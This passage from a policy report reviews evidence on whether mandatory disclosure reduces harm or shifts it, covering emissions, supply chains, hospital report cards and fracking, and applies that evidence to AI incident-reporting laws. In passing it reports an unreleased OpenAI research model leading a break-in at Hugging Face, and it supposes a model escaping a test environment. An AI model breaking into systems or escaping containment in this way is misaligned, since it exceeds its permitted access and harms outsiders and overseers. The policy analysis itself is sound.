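The 7% reduction equaled about 130 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour at an average covered plant. Some of it probably came from switching fuels, because covered plants that burned coal or oil became much more likely than exempt ones to do so.

The evidence of shifting comes from the second comparison. All the plants in it were exempt, so a general cause such as cheaper gas should have affected both groups. The main difference was whether the owner also had a large plant whose emissions were now public. Yang and colleagues infer that these owners made their visible plants cleaner partly by shifting emissions to the less visible ones. They argue that companies would not do this unless they expected disclosure to hurt them.

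Shifting could also distort the first comparison. If the rule made some exempt plants dirtier, covered plants would look better beside them even if they had not improved. Yang and colleagues therefore removed the exempt plants that belonged to covered companies and repeated the calculation. The reduction was still 6.4%, so most of it was not due to shifting making the exempt plants dirtier.

In the published version, Yang, Muller and Liang conclude that the reduction "no longer holds at the firm level". This does not prove that companies moved all the pollution they had appeared to cut.

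One reason is that both company-level comparisons depend on the few companies that had no covered plant. These companies account for only about 50 (7%) of the study's 744 yearly company observations. The 25% estimate, which compares each company with its own past, is also not statistically significant by the usual standard. The 56% estimate is significant but does not compare each company with its own past.

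Plant size is another reason. An exempt plant generally emits less than 25,000 tonnes a year, while a big coal plant can emit millions. Consider an invented company with one plant of each kind, whose output stays the same:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered plant, 2,000,000 MWh | 1,800,000 tonnes | 1,674,000 tonnes | −7% |
| Exempt plant, 20,000 MWh | 18,000 tonnes | 22,500 tonnes | +25% |
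| Company total | 1,818,000 tonnes | 1,696,500 tonnes | −6.7% |
| Simple average of the two plants' rates | 0.90 tonnes per MWh | 0.98 tonnes per MWh | +9% |

The exempt plant got much dirtier, but this cancelled less than a twentieth of the covered plant's reduction. The company looks worse only under a simple average, which counts both plants equally. Yang and colleagues use a weighted average. If the weights reflect output, small exempt plants could hardly cancel a 7% cut at large ones, and imprecise estimates may be a bigger reason why the study found no company-level reduction. The NBER digest of the study describes the reduction as "partially offset", which fits this arithmetic better than a full offset would.

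A higher emission rate also does not show that a company moved production, because a plant that burns twice as much fuel to make twice as much electricity has the same rate as before. The study is good evidence that companies treated their exempt plants differently once their covered plants became more visible, but it does not show how many tonnes of emissions they moved.

Muller, one of the three economists, concludes in *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel-fired power plants* (2024) that policymakers should make reporting as broad as possible. Nobody would have noticed the change at the exempt plants if the government had not collected separate figures for them. Anyone who read only the GHGRP data would have seen cleaner plants and no sign of harm elsewhere.

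### From British companies to their suppliers

Since late 2013, companies incorporated in the UK and listed on certain major exchanges have had to publish the emissions from their own operations worldwide and from the energy they buy. They do not have to publish their suppliers' emissions. When the government consulted on the rule, some supporters of a broader rule warned that companies could lower their reported emissions by outsourcing if suppliers were left out. The government left suppliers out because it thought including them would cost businesses too much.

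*The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* (Deng, Hung and Wang, 2024) compared 321 of these companies with 522 others from the European Economic Area listed on the same exchanges. After the rule began, the UK companies' own emissions fell relative to the comparison group. Their supply-chain emissions rose by 4.3%, and their total emissions barely changed.

The 4.3% figure is uncertain. Fewer than 6% of the companies published supply-chain emissions, so the study uses estimates from a data provider, S&P Trucost. Critics argue that such estimates mostly reflect a company's size, growth and industry. The UK companies' sales also rose relative to the comparison group, while their supply-chain emissions per unit of sales hardly changed, so some of the increase may reflect higher sales.

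A second test is more persuasive because it uses the suppliers' own direct emissions, which are easier to measure. Deng and colleagues followed three groups of suppliers, all listed on stock exchanges:

| Suppliers | Direct emissions after the UK rule |
|---|---|
| Foreign suppliers of UK companies | Rose |
| Foreign suppliers of the comparison companies | Fell |
| UK suppliers of UK companies, which had to report their own emissions | Fell |

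The increase was larger among foreign suppliers that had a greater share of UK customers, had worked with them for longer, or were in industries with fewer customers to choose from. These suppliers would find it hardest to refuse polluting work. There was no sign that UK companies had taken on unusually many new suppliers, so they seem to have relied on existing ones.

The United States and Japan had the most suppliers in both foreign groups, so the results do not fit a simple story of pollution moving to poor countries with weak rules. After those two, the UK companies' suppliers were most often in France, Germany and Australia, while the comparison companies' were in South Korea, China and Taiwan, so national trends could explain some of the difference between the groups.

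Tan, Luo and Su (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about supply chains in a much broader study, *Mandatory GHG Disclosure and Corporate Emissions*. They examined disclosure rules in 45 countries from 2000 to 2023 and found that the rules reduced emission intensity, meaning emissions relative to a company's activity, by 7.5%. They also found that supply-chain emissions fell, which they interpret as a real improvement rather than a transfer of emissions to suppliers.

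Both studies could be right. An average across 45 countries can hide a shift of emissions in one of them, and the rules differ in what they cover. A company can also reduce its emissions relative to its sales while its total emissions grow. The UK study is better evidence on where emissions went, because it examines the suppliers directly. The 45-country study is a good reason not to assume every disclosure rule has the same effect.

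Another result suggests that whether harm moves to suppliers depends largely on whether they must report it too. Deng (2025), in *The Effect of Customer Demand for Carbon Disclosures along Supply Chains*, studied a programme in which companies ask their suppliers to disclose emissions. The suppliers' direct emissions fell after their customers joined, and fell more when the customers had greater bargaining power. A powerful customer can apparently push emissions onto a supplier or press it to reduce them, and has more reason to press for reductions when somebody is looking at the supplier's figures.

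### Toxic releases and imports

American evidence on toxic pollution covers a longer period. Li and Zhou (2017), in *Offshoring Pollution while Offshoring Production?*, linked confidential census records on trade and production to the TRI. Their data cover more than 8,000 companies and 18,000 plants from 1992 to 2009. When low-wage countries' share of a company's imports rose by 10 percentage points, toxic emissions at its American plants fell by 4 to 6%.

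Several details suggest that emissions fell because companies moved polluting production abroad rather than because they adopted cleaner technology. The goods they imported from low-wage countries came from more polluting industries than their other imports. Their American plants shifted to cleaner industries, produced less waste and spent less on pollution control. If the plants had been installing better filters, that spending would probably have risen.

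According to Zhou's article in The Conversation, *When some US firms move production overseas, they also offshore their pollution*, low-wage countries' share of manufacturers' imports rose from 7% to 23% over the period, while American manufacturers' toxic air emissions fell by more than half. If emissions fall by 4 to 6% for every 10-percentage-point rise in that share, the 16-point rise implies a fall of roughly 6 to 10%. This estimate leaves out plants that closed completely, but it suggests that offshoring within surviving companies explains only a modest part of the decline.

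The study also cannot show that disclosure caused the offshoring. The TRI already existed in 1992, so the study has no period without it for comparison. Companies also had other reasons to import from low-wage countries, including cheaper labour and weaker limits on pollution. Companies offshored more pollution if their plants were in counties with better-educated residents, higher voter turnout or stronger environmental groups. Public pressure therefore seems to have mattered, and the TRI may have helped residents apply it. More productive companies, and those that invested more in research and their brands, offshored less.

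### Why better measurement at home can push production abroad

In *Measuring Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, the economists Mahieux, Sapra and Zhang (2025) also work out when leakage should occur. In their model, companies can make a product themselves or buy it from a foreign supplier. Investors mark down companies for the future costs they expect from emissions, but they react less to emissions figures they do not trust. The domestic regulator can improve the measurement of domestic emissions but not of the supplier's.

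As a simplified example, suppose investors take $1 off a company's value for each tonne it emits at home, but only 40 cents for each tonne its foreign supplier emits, because they have little confidence in the supplier's figures. Moving a tonne abroad saves the company 60 cents, so it will move production if that costs less than 60 cents per tonne. If the regulator then makes domestic figures more precise, and investors respond by taking off $1.20 for each tonne at home, the saving rises to 80 cents and more production moves abroad.

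Covering the supplier has the opposite effect. If investors trust the supplier's figures enough to charge 90 cents a tonne, the saving falls to 30 cents, and some production returns. Mahieux and colleagues call this "reverse emissions leakage". It is beneficial only if domestic measurement is already good enough, because otherwise production would return to factories whose emissions investors also can't judge properly. The researchers conclude that regulators in different countries should coordinate, and warn rich countries against tightening their own rules alone.

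This is a model of investors and carbon, so it can't predict what AI developers will do. But the mechanism requires only that outsiders can see one version of an activity better than another, so it can operate even when a company breaks no rules and hides nothing.

Companies can also shift effort from reducing one kind of harm to reducing another. Jiang, Kang and Liang (2024), in *The Externalities of ESG Disclosure*, studied Chinese companies during a national campaign against poverty. Those that had to disclose their contributions donated more than other companies but also polluted more. The effect was stronger in companies short of money, as one would expect if the donations used funds that might have paid for pollution control. A developer with a limited safety budget could likewise concentrate on the four kinds of incident that California lists and neglect everyday harms that no law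 requires it to report.

### Companies that left the disclosure system

Some companies covered by American securities law responded more directly: they stopped reporting without moving their business. *Why Do Firms Go Dark?* (Leuz, Triantis and Wang, 2008) identified 484 companies that stopped reporting to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) between 1998 and 2004 while their shares continued to trade. About 300 of them stopped in 2003 and 2004, after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had made reporting more expensive.

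A company could generally stop reporting if it had fewer than 300 shareholders of record. A bank or broker that held shares for thousands of customers counted as one shareholder, so some companies stopped reporting even though they had many investors.

Managers usually said they wanted to save money, which was often plausible because the companies tended to be small and in financial trouble. But their share prices fell by about 10% on average when they announced the decision. Companies with fewer independent directors, and those with more spare cash for insiders to misuse, were more likely to leave. Afterwards, few companies published even information that would have cost little to publish, such as accounts on their own websites. Leuz and colleagues conclude that some were saving money and others were protecting insiders from scrutiny.

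Companies were less likely to stop reporting to the SEC if their state would still have required some disclosure, which suggests that overlapping duties made leaving less attractive. Some states required companies incorporated there to give shareholders financial statements, either automatically or on request, while nine, including Delaware, did not.

Foreign companies had a harder time leaving. Until 2007, most had to show that they had fewer than 300 American shareholders, and this time the customers for whom banks and brokers held shares were counted individually. The SEC then made leaving much easier. *Why Do Foreign Firms Leave U.S. Equity Markets?* (Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz, 2008) counts 144 foreign companies that left between 2002 and 2008, 73 of them after the new rule. Departures jumped in the second half of 2007 but returned to normal in 2008.

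Doidge and colleagues found no clear evidence that investors welcomed the easier exit, or that the companies that used it were those Sarbanes-Oxley had hurt most. Both should have been true if the act had driven these companies out. The companies that left were growing slowly and had little need to raise money, so access to American investors was worth less to them. This suggests that the value of a market matters at least as much as the burden of its rules. An AI developer that depends on European or Californian customers has a strong reason to stay, while one with few customers there would lose little by leaving.

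### How AI developers could do the same

AI developers can shift harm outside the scope of a reporting duty in five ways. Most of these shifts already happen for other reasons, so it is hard to tell whether the duty has contributed.

| Possible response | Does it happen? | Evidence that companies do it to avoid reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the company elsewhere | Companies have threatened it | None public |
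| Keeping a model internal | Yes | None public |
| Delaying or withholding a product in the EU | Yes, repeatedly | Weak: companies mostly blamed privacy and competition rules |
| Having contractors or affiliates run tests | Yes | None public |
| Leaving duties to the companies that deploy a model | Yes, because of how the laws divide responsibility | None public |

A developer that moved its head office would still be covered by laws that apply wherever its product is offered, as New York's and the EU's do, unless it also gave up its customers there. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave. In California, where the law's territorial reach is less clear, a developer that left might argue that its duties had ended.

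A developer that does not release a model can avoid publishing a transparency report on it in California and may stay outside the EU's rules. However, California's confidential reports still cover internal use.

An internal model can still harm outsiders, as happened when OpenAI's unreleased research model played the leading part in the break-in at Hugging Face. But companies also hold models back because the models are unfinished, expensive to run or dangerous. Without internal documents about a decision to hold a model back, outsiders can't tell whether a reporting duty influenced it.

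**Withholding a product from the EU** is the best-documented response. Google opened its chatbot Bard to 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but left out the EU, where Bard launched two months later after discussions with the Irish privacy regulator. In June 2024 Apple delayed several features in the EU, including its AI assistant tools, and blamed the bloc's competition rules for digital platforms. The following month Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal model, which could process images as well as text, from the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. Much of that dispute concerned the use of Europeans' personal data for training.

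These cases show that AI companies will treat the EU differently when its rules trouble them. They do not show that a duty to report incidents would be enough to make them do so, since reporting an incident costs far less than redesigning a product or retraining a model. Withholding a product also differs from what the British companies did, because it prevents harm in Europe without moving it elsewhere. If Europeans can't use a chatbot, it will not give them dangerous advice, and Americans do not receive more of it as a result. Europeans also lose the product's benefits, though, and its harms elsewhere continue, possibly without being reported to the EU.

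Developers already hire outside companies to test their models, as Anthropic did with Irregular. Under the American laws, the developer must still report incidents that involve its models, but its deadline doesn't begin until it learns of them. The contractor has no duty to tell the state, because it has trained no frontier model. If the contractor kept poor records, or its contract didn't require it to tell the developer about incidents, an incident could stay out of the official record without anyone breaking the reporting rule.

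A developer can sell access to a model and let its customers build the finished products. In the EU, a customer that builds a high-risk system will generally have to report serious incidents involving it, but the American laws do not cover most such customers. The American approach resembles the UK carbon rule, where reporting stopped at the boundary of the company. But selling models to other businesses was common long before these laws, so the practice itself is not evidence of avoidance.

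The lack of evidence for deliberate shifting in AI is not very reassuring, because the existing records would probably look much the same if shifting were common. The American laws are too new to have produced much evidence, and researchers can't repeat the comparison that Yang and colleagues made because they have no equivalent of the separate federal data on small power plants.

### When one place's rule spreads

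Although harm can move to places without a disclosure rule, a rule can also lead to disclosure outside the jurisdiction that made it. California's data-breach law, in force since July 2003, required companies to tell Californians when somebody had obtained certain kinds of personal information about them. In early 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint, which had sold personal records to criminals posing as legitimate businesses, notified about 35,000 people in California. No other state had such a law. After protests from officials and the public in other states, the company notified roughly 110,000 more people elsewhere in the country.

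A company voluntarily, though under pressure, applied California's rule to people the law did not protect. Other states soon began copying the rule, and by 2018 all 50 had such a law.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the European version of this process the "Brussels effect" in 2012. She argues that companies will follow strict EU rules worldwide if the European market is too valuable to give up, they can't escape the rules by moving, and running two versions of a product or process costs more than applying the stricter standard everywhere. Other governments may then adopt similar rules, sometimes because companies that already comply want their competitors to do the same.

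In the spring of 2018, in response to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, Microsoft extended the regulation's main privacy rights to its customers around the world. Facebook moved the contracts of about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish subsidiary to its American parent, which took them out of the regulation's reach, though it said it would offer everyone the same privacy controls. Facebook only had to change which company its users had an agreement with, without moving an office or a server. AI companies could do this much more easily than a manufacturer could move a factory.

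Disclosure rules in other fields have also had effects beyond the companies they cover. Deng and colleagues cite one study in which the UK carbon rule improved disclosure by similar companies in nearby countries, and another in which suppliers' human rights performance improved after California required companies to disclose how they check their supply chains. Such effects can make leakage harder to detect, because companies that copy the rule can no longer serve as a comparison for what would have happened without it.

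Some of this has already happened with AI. New York and Illinois borrowed California's definitions, and someone in Nairobi can read a safety framework that a developer publishes to comply with California law. A developer would also have little reason to monitor for incidents in only one state, since its models run on the same infrastructure for customers in many places. If a law leads the developer to monitor its models better, people elsewhere may benefit.

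Incident reports are less likely to spread in this way because a developer can use one monitoring system everywhere and still send its findings only to the authorities that require them. ChoicePoint came under pressure because the Californians it notified could talk about their letters, and people in other states then wanted to know whether they were affected. Under the AI laws, the reports go to officials who keep them confidential, so a Kenyan regulator might never learn of a report to California or the EU and would then have no reason to ask for a copy.

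## Does disclosure reduce harm, and does the public have to see it?

Disclosure usually changes what firms do, though not dramatically. In the best studies, which cover greenhouse gases, fracking and mine safety, the harm fell by roughly 8 to 17% compared with firms or places not covered by the disclosure rule. Almost all of this evidence is about information anyone could read. The AI laws keep individual incident reports confidential, and the few studies that bear on confidential reporting suggest it changes conduct less.

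### How much firms change

Under the GHGRP, American facilities began measuring their greenhouse gas emissions in January 2010, but the EPA published no figures until January 2012. Tomar (2022), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, compared these facilities with Canadian ones, which already had to disclose their emissions. After the EPA published the figures, the American facilities' emissions fell by 7.9% relative to those of Canadian facilities in the same industries. Tomar left out power plants, so this result is separate from the 7% reduction that Yang and colleagues found at power plants covered by the same programme.

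A facility can also cut its emissions by producing less. When Tomar added up the figures by company, emissions had fallen relative to the cost of goods sold, and companies had spent more on equipment. These company figures are rough because they exclude two-thirds of the facilities. Emissions also fell in industries that can't easily move production abroad, which makes such moves a less likely explanation.

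Two teams studied the UK's 2013 rule requiring listed companies to disclose their emissions. Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, found that emissions fell by about 8% relative to those of other European companies. Jouvenot and Krueger, in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, put the reduction at about 15%.

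| | Downar and colleagues | Jouvenot and Krueger |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the figures | Verified reports from individual industrial sites | Companies' voluntary reports and commercial estimates |
| Emissions counted | Direct emissions from European sites in the EU's carbon trading scheme | Each company's total emissions |
| Cut in emissions | 8% | 15% |
| Cut relative to size or activity | 10% (sales) or 13% (cost of goods sold) | 17% (tangible assets) |
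| Cut in emissions in a 2020 draft | 14% | 12% |

The teams measured different things, and statistical choices also affect the estimates. In Jouvenot and Krueger's simple averages, British companies' emissions fell by 14.2% and other European companies' by 3.7%, a gap of 10.5 percentage points. The gap grew to about 15% when they allowed for differences in industry and company characteristics. The draft figures, which Tomar cites, show how much an estimate can change between versions of the same paper.

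The 8% figure deserves more weight because it comes from verified data. But Downar and colleagues couldn't observe emissions from sites outside Europe, so a company that moved emissions from Spain to Brazil would seem to have reduced them.

The fracking study does not rely on companies' own figures. Fracking releases oil and gas by pumping fluid into rock at high pressure, and produces large amounts of salty, toxic wastewater. From about 2010, many American states required operators to disclose where each new well was, who ran it and which chemicals they used. In *Internalizing Externalities*, Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025) used 325,351 water readings from 2,209 watersheds to track four salts common in fracking wastewater in nearby rivers and streams. States introduced their rules at different times, so the researchers could compare watersheds with fracking to nearby ones without it, before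 and after each rule.

Concentrations of the four salts fell by 9 to 14%, although the drop in bromide was generally not statistically significant. Measures of water quality unrelated to fracking did not show the same improvement, and the salts did not decline significantly where companies drilled only conventional wells, which the rules didn't cover. Salt levels tend to spike three to six months after drilling starts, when a well produces a lot of wastewater, and these spikes shrank by 22%. Spills and leaks also became less likely. Operators drilled slightly fewer new wells, but most of the improvement came from running each well more carefully.

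This is the strongest evidence that disclosure reduces real harm, because an operator can't improve a river's condition by changing how it reports.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made listed companies that own mines include safety citations and injuries in their financial reports. Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners had no such duty. Citations fell by about 11%, injuries by 13% and productivity by 0.9%, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* Mine operators report the injuries themselves, so the fall in injuries could reflect underreporting. But government inspectors issue the citations, and Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* notes that the 11% figure is per hour of inspection, so fewer inspections would not explain it.

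AI harms may not fall by a similar percentage. Emissions, spills and mining injuries are familiar problems that firms often know how to reduce. Tomar cites a boiler whose owner cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 4% with new controls that took three days to install. A developer whose model escapes from a test environment may not know how to prevent another escape, even under heavy pressure.

### Why firms respond

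**Investors** reacted to pollution registers in both the US and the EU. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the TRI lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the EPA released its first figures in June 1989. *On the Obligation to Provide Environmental Information in the 21st century* (Massier and Römer, 2012) found that share prices of listed German companies also did worse than expected when the EU published its register. A lower share price gives managers a reason to pollute less, but these results don't show whether companies reduced their pollution.

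The mine study links investors more closely to companies' conduct. Mining companies must announce especially serious safety orders to investors in a separate filing. When a safety problem appeared in such a filing as well as on the safety regulator's website, share prices typically fell by 1.4 percentage points more than when it appeared only on the website, and mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much. Jouvenot and Krueger found that large investors moved their money away from British companies with high emissions after the UK rule.

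Tomar, however, could not draw a strong conclusion about investors from the GHGRP. One possible reason is that the EPA publishes emissions by facility, and matching facilities to their owners took 50 to 100 hours. Investors need a company's name, a total for the whole company and prompt publication. They also need a way to punish the company, such as selling its shares, which is harder if the company is privately owned.

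**Comparison with peers** can reveal a problem managers didn't know about. The manager of a cement works knows how much fuel it burns, but may not know that a rival makes the same amount of cement with less. Tomar tested this by ranking facilities on their carbon dioxide emissions relative to estimated output. Those that ranked badly on their 2010 figures made larger cuts in 2012, when those figures became public. Their 2011 ranking, which outsiders could not yet calculate, did not help predict the cuts. If inefficient plants were simply catching up over time, the 2011 ranking should have predicted the cuts better.

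Facilities also cut emissions more if their owners regularly looked up other companies' financial filings. The difference was 7.2% in the larger of two samples. Emissions also became more similar within industries in both Tomar's study and Jouvenot and Krueger's.

This mechanism works only if developers report figures in comparable units. A developer that reported ten incidents can't tell whether it did badly unless other developers define an incident the same way and disclose how much people use their products. A list of anonymous rates would be enough to show it whether most of the industry was doing better.

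**Fear of later regulation** seems to have influenced some facilities. Facilities in states whose senators had voted more often for climate legislation cut their emissions by 5.1% more than the others. House members' voting records made no significant difference. Tomar suggests that the Senate may have mattered more because a major climate bill had passed the House but stalled in the Senate. This kind of pressure can work without the wider public seeing the problem, as long as legislators can see it.

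**Local pressure** was important in fracking. After the disclosure rules began, local newspapers ran more stories about fracking's environmental effects, anti-fracking groups gained volunteers and protests became more common. Water quality improved more in counties that had a local newspaper or environmental group, and in those with more protests. These counties may have differed in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the main result. But water quality improved further when the central website got better at distributing the disclosures, as one would expect if people were using the information.

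Residents usually couldn't trace salt in a river to one operator, but they could still put pressure on operators because they knew who was drilling nearby and when. The closest equivalent for AI might be the patients of one hospital or the parents at one school. They would need to know which product it used and what had gone wrong there, so a national total would be of little use to them.

### Avoiding the difficult cases

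A firm can also improve its record by refusing the work most likely to go wrong. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published hospitals' and surgeons' death rates for coronary bypass surgery. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found that these "report cards" led hospitals and surgeons to choose healthier patients.

The researchers judged how ill elderly patients were from their hospital costs and days in hospital during the previous year. By these measures, bypass patients in the two states became 3.7 to 5.3% less ill relative to those elsewhere, but heart attack patients did not. Heart attack patients are an important check because hospitals have little choice about whom to admit in an emergency.

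The number of bypass operations on heart attack patients rose, but only among the healthier ones. Costs rose and health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients. One benefit was that more of the severely ill patients went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better at treating them. But Dranove and colleagues concluded that, at least in the short run, the report cards did more harm than good.

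The states had tried to prevent this by adjusting the death rates for how ill the patients were. But a surgeon who examines a patient can notice risks that don't appear in a database. A few unlucky deaths could also ruin a surgeon's reputation, even if the adjustment was right on average. In a separate survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of cardiac surgeons said the report cards led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

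Earlier research on New York had found large improvements in care. Those studies included only patients who had the operation, so they missed any harm to those whom surgeons had turned away.

An AI developer could do the same by withdrawing its product from the people or tasks most likely to produce a reportable incident. Suppose 10,000 people use a mental health chatbot and 1,000 of them are in crisis. The chatbot is imperfect, but people in crisis do better with it than without it.

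| | Chatbot serves everyone | Chatbot turns away people in crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harms among the other 9,000 people | 9 | 9 |
| Serious harms among the 1,000 in crisis | 20 | 30 |
| Total harms | 29 | 39 |
| Harms in the developer's record | 29 | 9 |

The developer's record improves by more than two-thirds while total harm rises by about a third. If the chatbot made people in crisis worse off, turning them away would be right, and the developer's record would improve just as much. Only information about the people turned away could distinguish the two cases.

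The American AI laws give developers little reason to behave like this, because they don't cover most everyday harms. The risk is greater under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which will make a single death or serious injury reportable. For example, a company that sold software for deciding which patients to treat first might avoid hospitals with the sickest patients. Confidential reporting should reduce this temptation because it does less damage to a company's reputation. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) reviews research on report cards and concludes that only public ones improve quality or affect which patients get treated.

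### What happens when only officials see the reports

*Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2003), a study of Wisconsin hospitals, comes closest to directly testing whether disclosure has to be public. In 2001 a group of employers rated 24 hospitals on deaths and complications and published the report in the Madison newspaper and sent it to employees' homes. The researchers randomly assigned the state's other 98 general hospitals to receive either a private report on their own performance or no report. About nine months later, they asked hospitals which of several improvement activities they had under way.

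| Average number of activities | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstetrics, out of seven | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Cardiac care, out of four | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

Private reports seem to have made only a small difference. The public reports had more effect, and hospitals with poor public scores in obstetrics were the most active in that area. These hospitals expected the report to damage their public image but not to affect their market share.

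One weakness of the comparison is that the researchers did not choose the 24 hospitals at random, although all three groups were similar in size and past performance. Another is that the survey covered activities rather than what happened to patients. A follow-up, *Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005), found that publication led to improvement in the area of care that the published report covered.

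Tomar's study of greenhouse gases supports the same conclusion but is easy to overinterpret. Tomar found no statistically significant reduction in emissions in 2010 and 2011, when facilities had begun to measure them but the public couldn't yet see the results. Most facilities had never recorded their emissions before the programme, so Tomar estimated them from carbon monoxide, which facilities did have to report. The 95% confidence interval for the change in those two years runs from about −3.1% to 11%, so a small cut is possible. Tomar describes the result as uncertain.

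It is also mainly a test of measurement rather than of reporting to a regulator. The first reports were due on 30 September 2011 and the EPA published them on 11 January 2012, so the agency held unpublished figures for little more than three months. Facilities knew that publication was coming, which should have encouraged early cuts and makes the lack of cuts more striking. But because the GHGRP did not limit emissions, the result can't show what would happen if a regulator could use confidential reports to make companies change.

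Other evidence suggests that even public information has more effect when people are likely to come across it. Mine safety records were on a government website before companies had to include them in their financial reports. Emissions from the British companies' European industrial sites were already public too, but anyone who wanted a company's total had to find its sites and add up their emissions. In both cases, conduct improved after the information appeared where investors would see it. An anonymised yearly summary on a state website could easily go unread.

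California's rules, under which officials see individual incident reports and the public gets only that summary, would affect each kind of pressure differently:

| Source of pressure | What remains under California's rules |
|---|---|
| Investors | Very little, unless the company or somebody else makes the incident public |
| Comparison with peers | Very little, because a combined total doesn't show how one company compares with another |
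| Fear of later regulation | Some, because officials may share reports with the legislature and governor |
| Local pressure | Almost none, because the public won't know which company or place was involved |
| Action by the regulator | As much as the law allows, because officials have the reports |

Companies may also fear regulation less when their data isn't public. In Tomar's study, changes in senators' voting records were significantly associated with emissions only after the data became public. Perhaps senators are more of a threat when voters and campaigners can use the same figures to demand action.

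Regulators could preserve some peer comparison by privately telling each developer how its incident rate compares with the industry's. This would cost little and wouldn't name any developer publicly. But there are only a few frontier developers, so companies might guess their rivals' rates. The Wisconsin study also gives little reason to expect private feedback to have a large effect.

The regulator's own power matters most when nobody else can see the reports. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, how they manage them, or whether they follow their safety frameworks. Officials are well placed to notice such statements because they can compare a developer's published framework with the risk summaries it files confidentially. However, the ban gives developers a reason to describe their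 risks honestly, not necessarily to reduce them.

Confidentiality could also help, because companies may be more candid if a report won't embarrass them. A regulator with candid reports and the power to order changes might reduce harm more than a public register of evasive reports would. The studies of pollution and hospitals do not test confidential reporting to such a regulator.

### What AI developers have done so far

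There is very little evidence that AI disclosure laws have changed how developers behave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged it too early to assess in detail how the new requirements would affect risk management or actual harm. It was published in February, about a month after California's law took effect.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores major AI developers on how much they disclose, offers some early evidence about the EU's code of practice. According to the index, the code probably came too late to affect the scores, but there were signs that it had changed the substance of what companies disclosed. Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, also helped write the code.

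*Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) found that, as of 3 September 2026, 1,394 pages describing models and other material on Hugging Face mentioned the EU AI Act. Of these, 1,128 (81%) contained short statements about who was responsible for complying, not how they complied. These figures may understate the law's effect, because a developer can publish the required documents without naming the act, and the study covered only pages in English. But even a detailed page would show only that a developer had changed its documentation.

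The clearest change in conduct was Anthropic's search of its old records for break-ins, which followed OpenAI's public announcement about Hugging Face. Anthropic appears to have been comparing itself with a peer, though a single case can't show how often this happens. If OpenAI had told only the EU's AI Office, and Hugging Face had never identified the intruder, Anthropic might not have known to look.

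## Can a duty to report discourage firms from looking?

A duty to report could in theory discourage firms from looking for harms. The AI incident laws require a company to report only what it knows, so it can avoid reporting a harm by not looking for it. Anthropic chose to search its old records, and there is no public evidence that any AI developer has cut back its testing to avoid reporting. The opposite problem, too many useless reports, has already occurred. In 2025 Amazon sent the American clearing house for child abuse material more than a million AI-related reports, 99.6% of which were false alarms.

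### Why silence doesn't always give a firm away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that firms will often reveal how good their products are even if no law requires it. Suppose ten companies sell chatbots, each with a different rate of harm, from one to ten per million conversations. Each company can prove its own rate, but customers know only the range. If all ten stay silent, customers expect the average rate, 5.5, from each, so the five safest gain by publishing theirs. Customers then expect an average of 8 from the remaining five, so the companies at 6 and 7 publish too. This continues until only the worst company is silent, and customers can work out its rate. Economists call this process unravelling, and if it always happened, a disclosure duty would add nothing.

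*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) explains that it fails when customers can't tell whether a silent company has tested its product. If we add to the example ten companies that have the same range of rates but have never measured the harm they cause, the four worst tested companies can hide among them. Customers then expect about 6.4 harms from any silent company, even though one of the four causes ten.

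This hurts the untested companies, whose true average is only 5.5, and gives them a reason to test. Suppose each extra harm that customers expect per million conversations costs a company $1 million in sales. Testing is then worth about $1.7 million on average, because a company can publish a rate of 6 or lower and keep quiet about anything worse.

A duty to publish every result removes this advantage. Customers know that a company that publishes nothing has not tested, so they expect 5.5 harms from it. A good result still raises sales, but a bad one lowers them, and on average the company gains nothing from the test. In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, a test keeps some value under the duty because the company can adjust its price to the result, but that value is always lower than without the duty.

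They conclude that either rule can be better for the public. A duty to report gives customers all the bad news companies have, while voluntary disclosure leads companies to collect more information and publish more good news. Their model leaves out that companies can fix the faults they find, a benefit of testing that matters a great deal for AI.

### When a test stops being worth its cost

Suppose a developer can test a model at a cost of 1 (in millions of dollars, say), and the test has a 0.2 probability of finding a fault. Fixing the fault is worth 10 to the developer, because it avoids losing customers and paying compensation later. If the developer must disclose the fault, the bad publicity and investigations cost it 6. Before subtracting the cost of the test, the expected gain from testing is:

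- Without a duty to disclose: 0.2 × 10 = 2.0
- With a duty to disclose: 0.2 × (10 − 6) = 0.8

The test costs 1, so the developer runs it without the duty but not with it. If 100 developers face the same choice and 20 of them have a fault, the results are:

| Rule | Developers that test | Faults fixed | Faults in the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Duty to disclose | 0 | 0 | 0 |
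| Duty to disclose, plus a large enough penalty for not testing | 100 | 20 | 20 |

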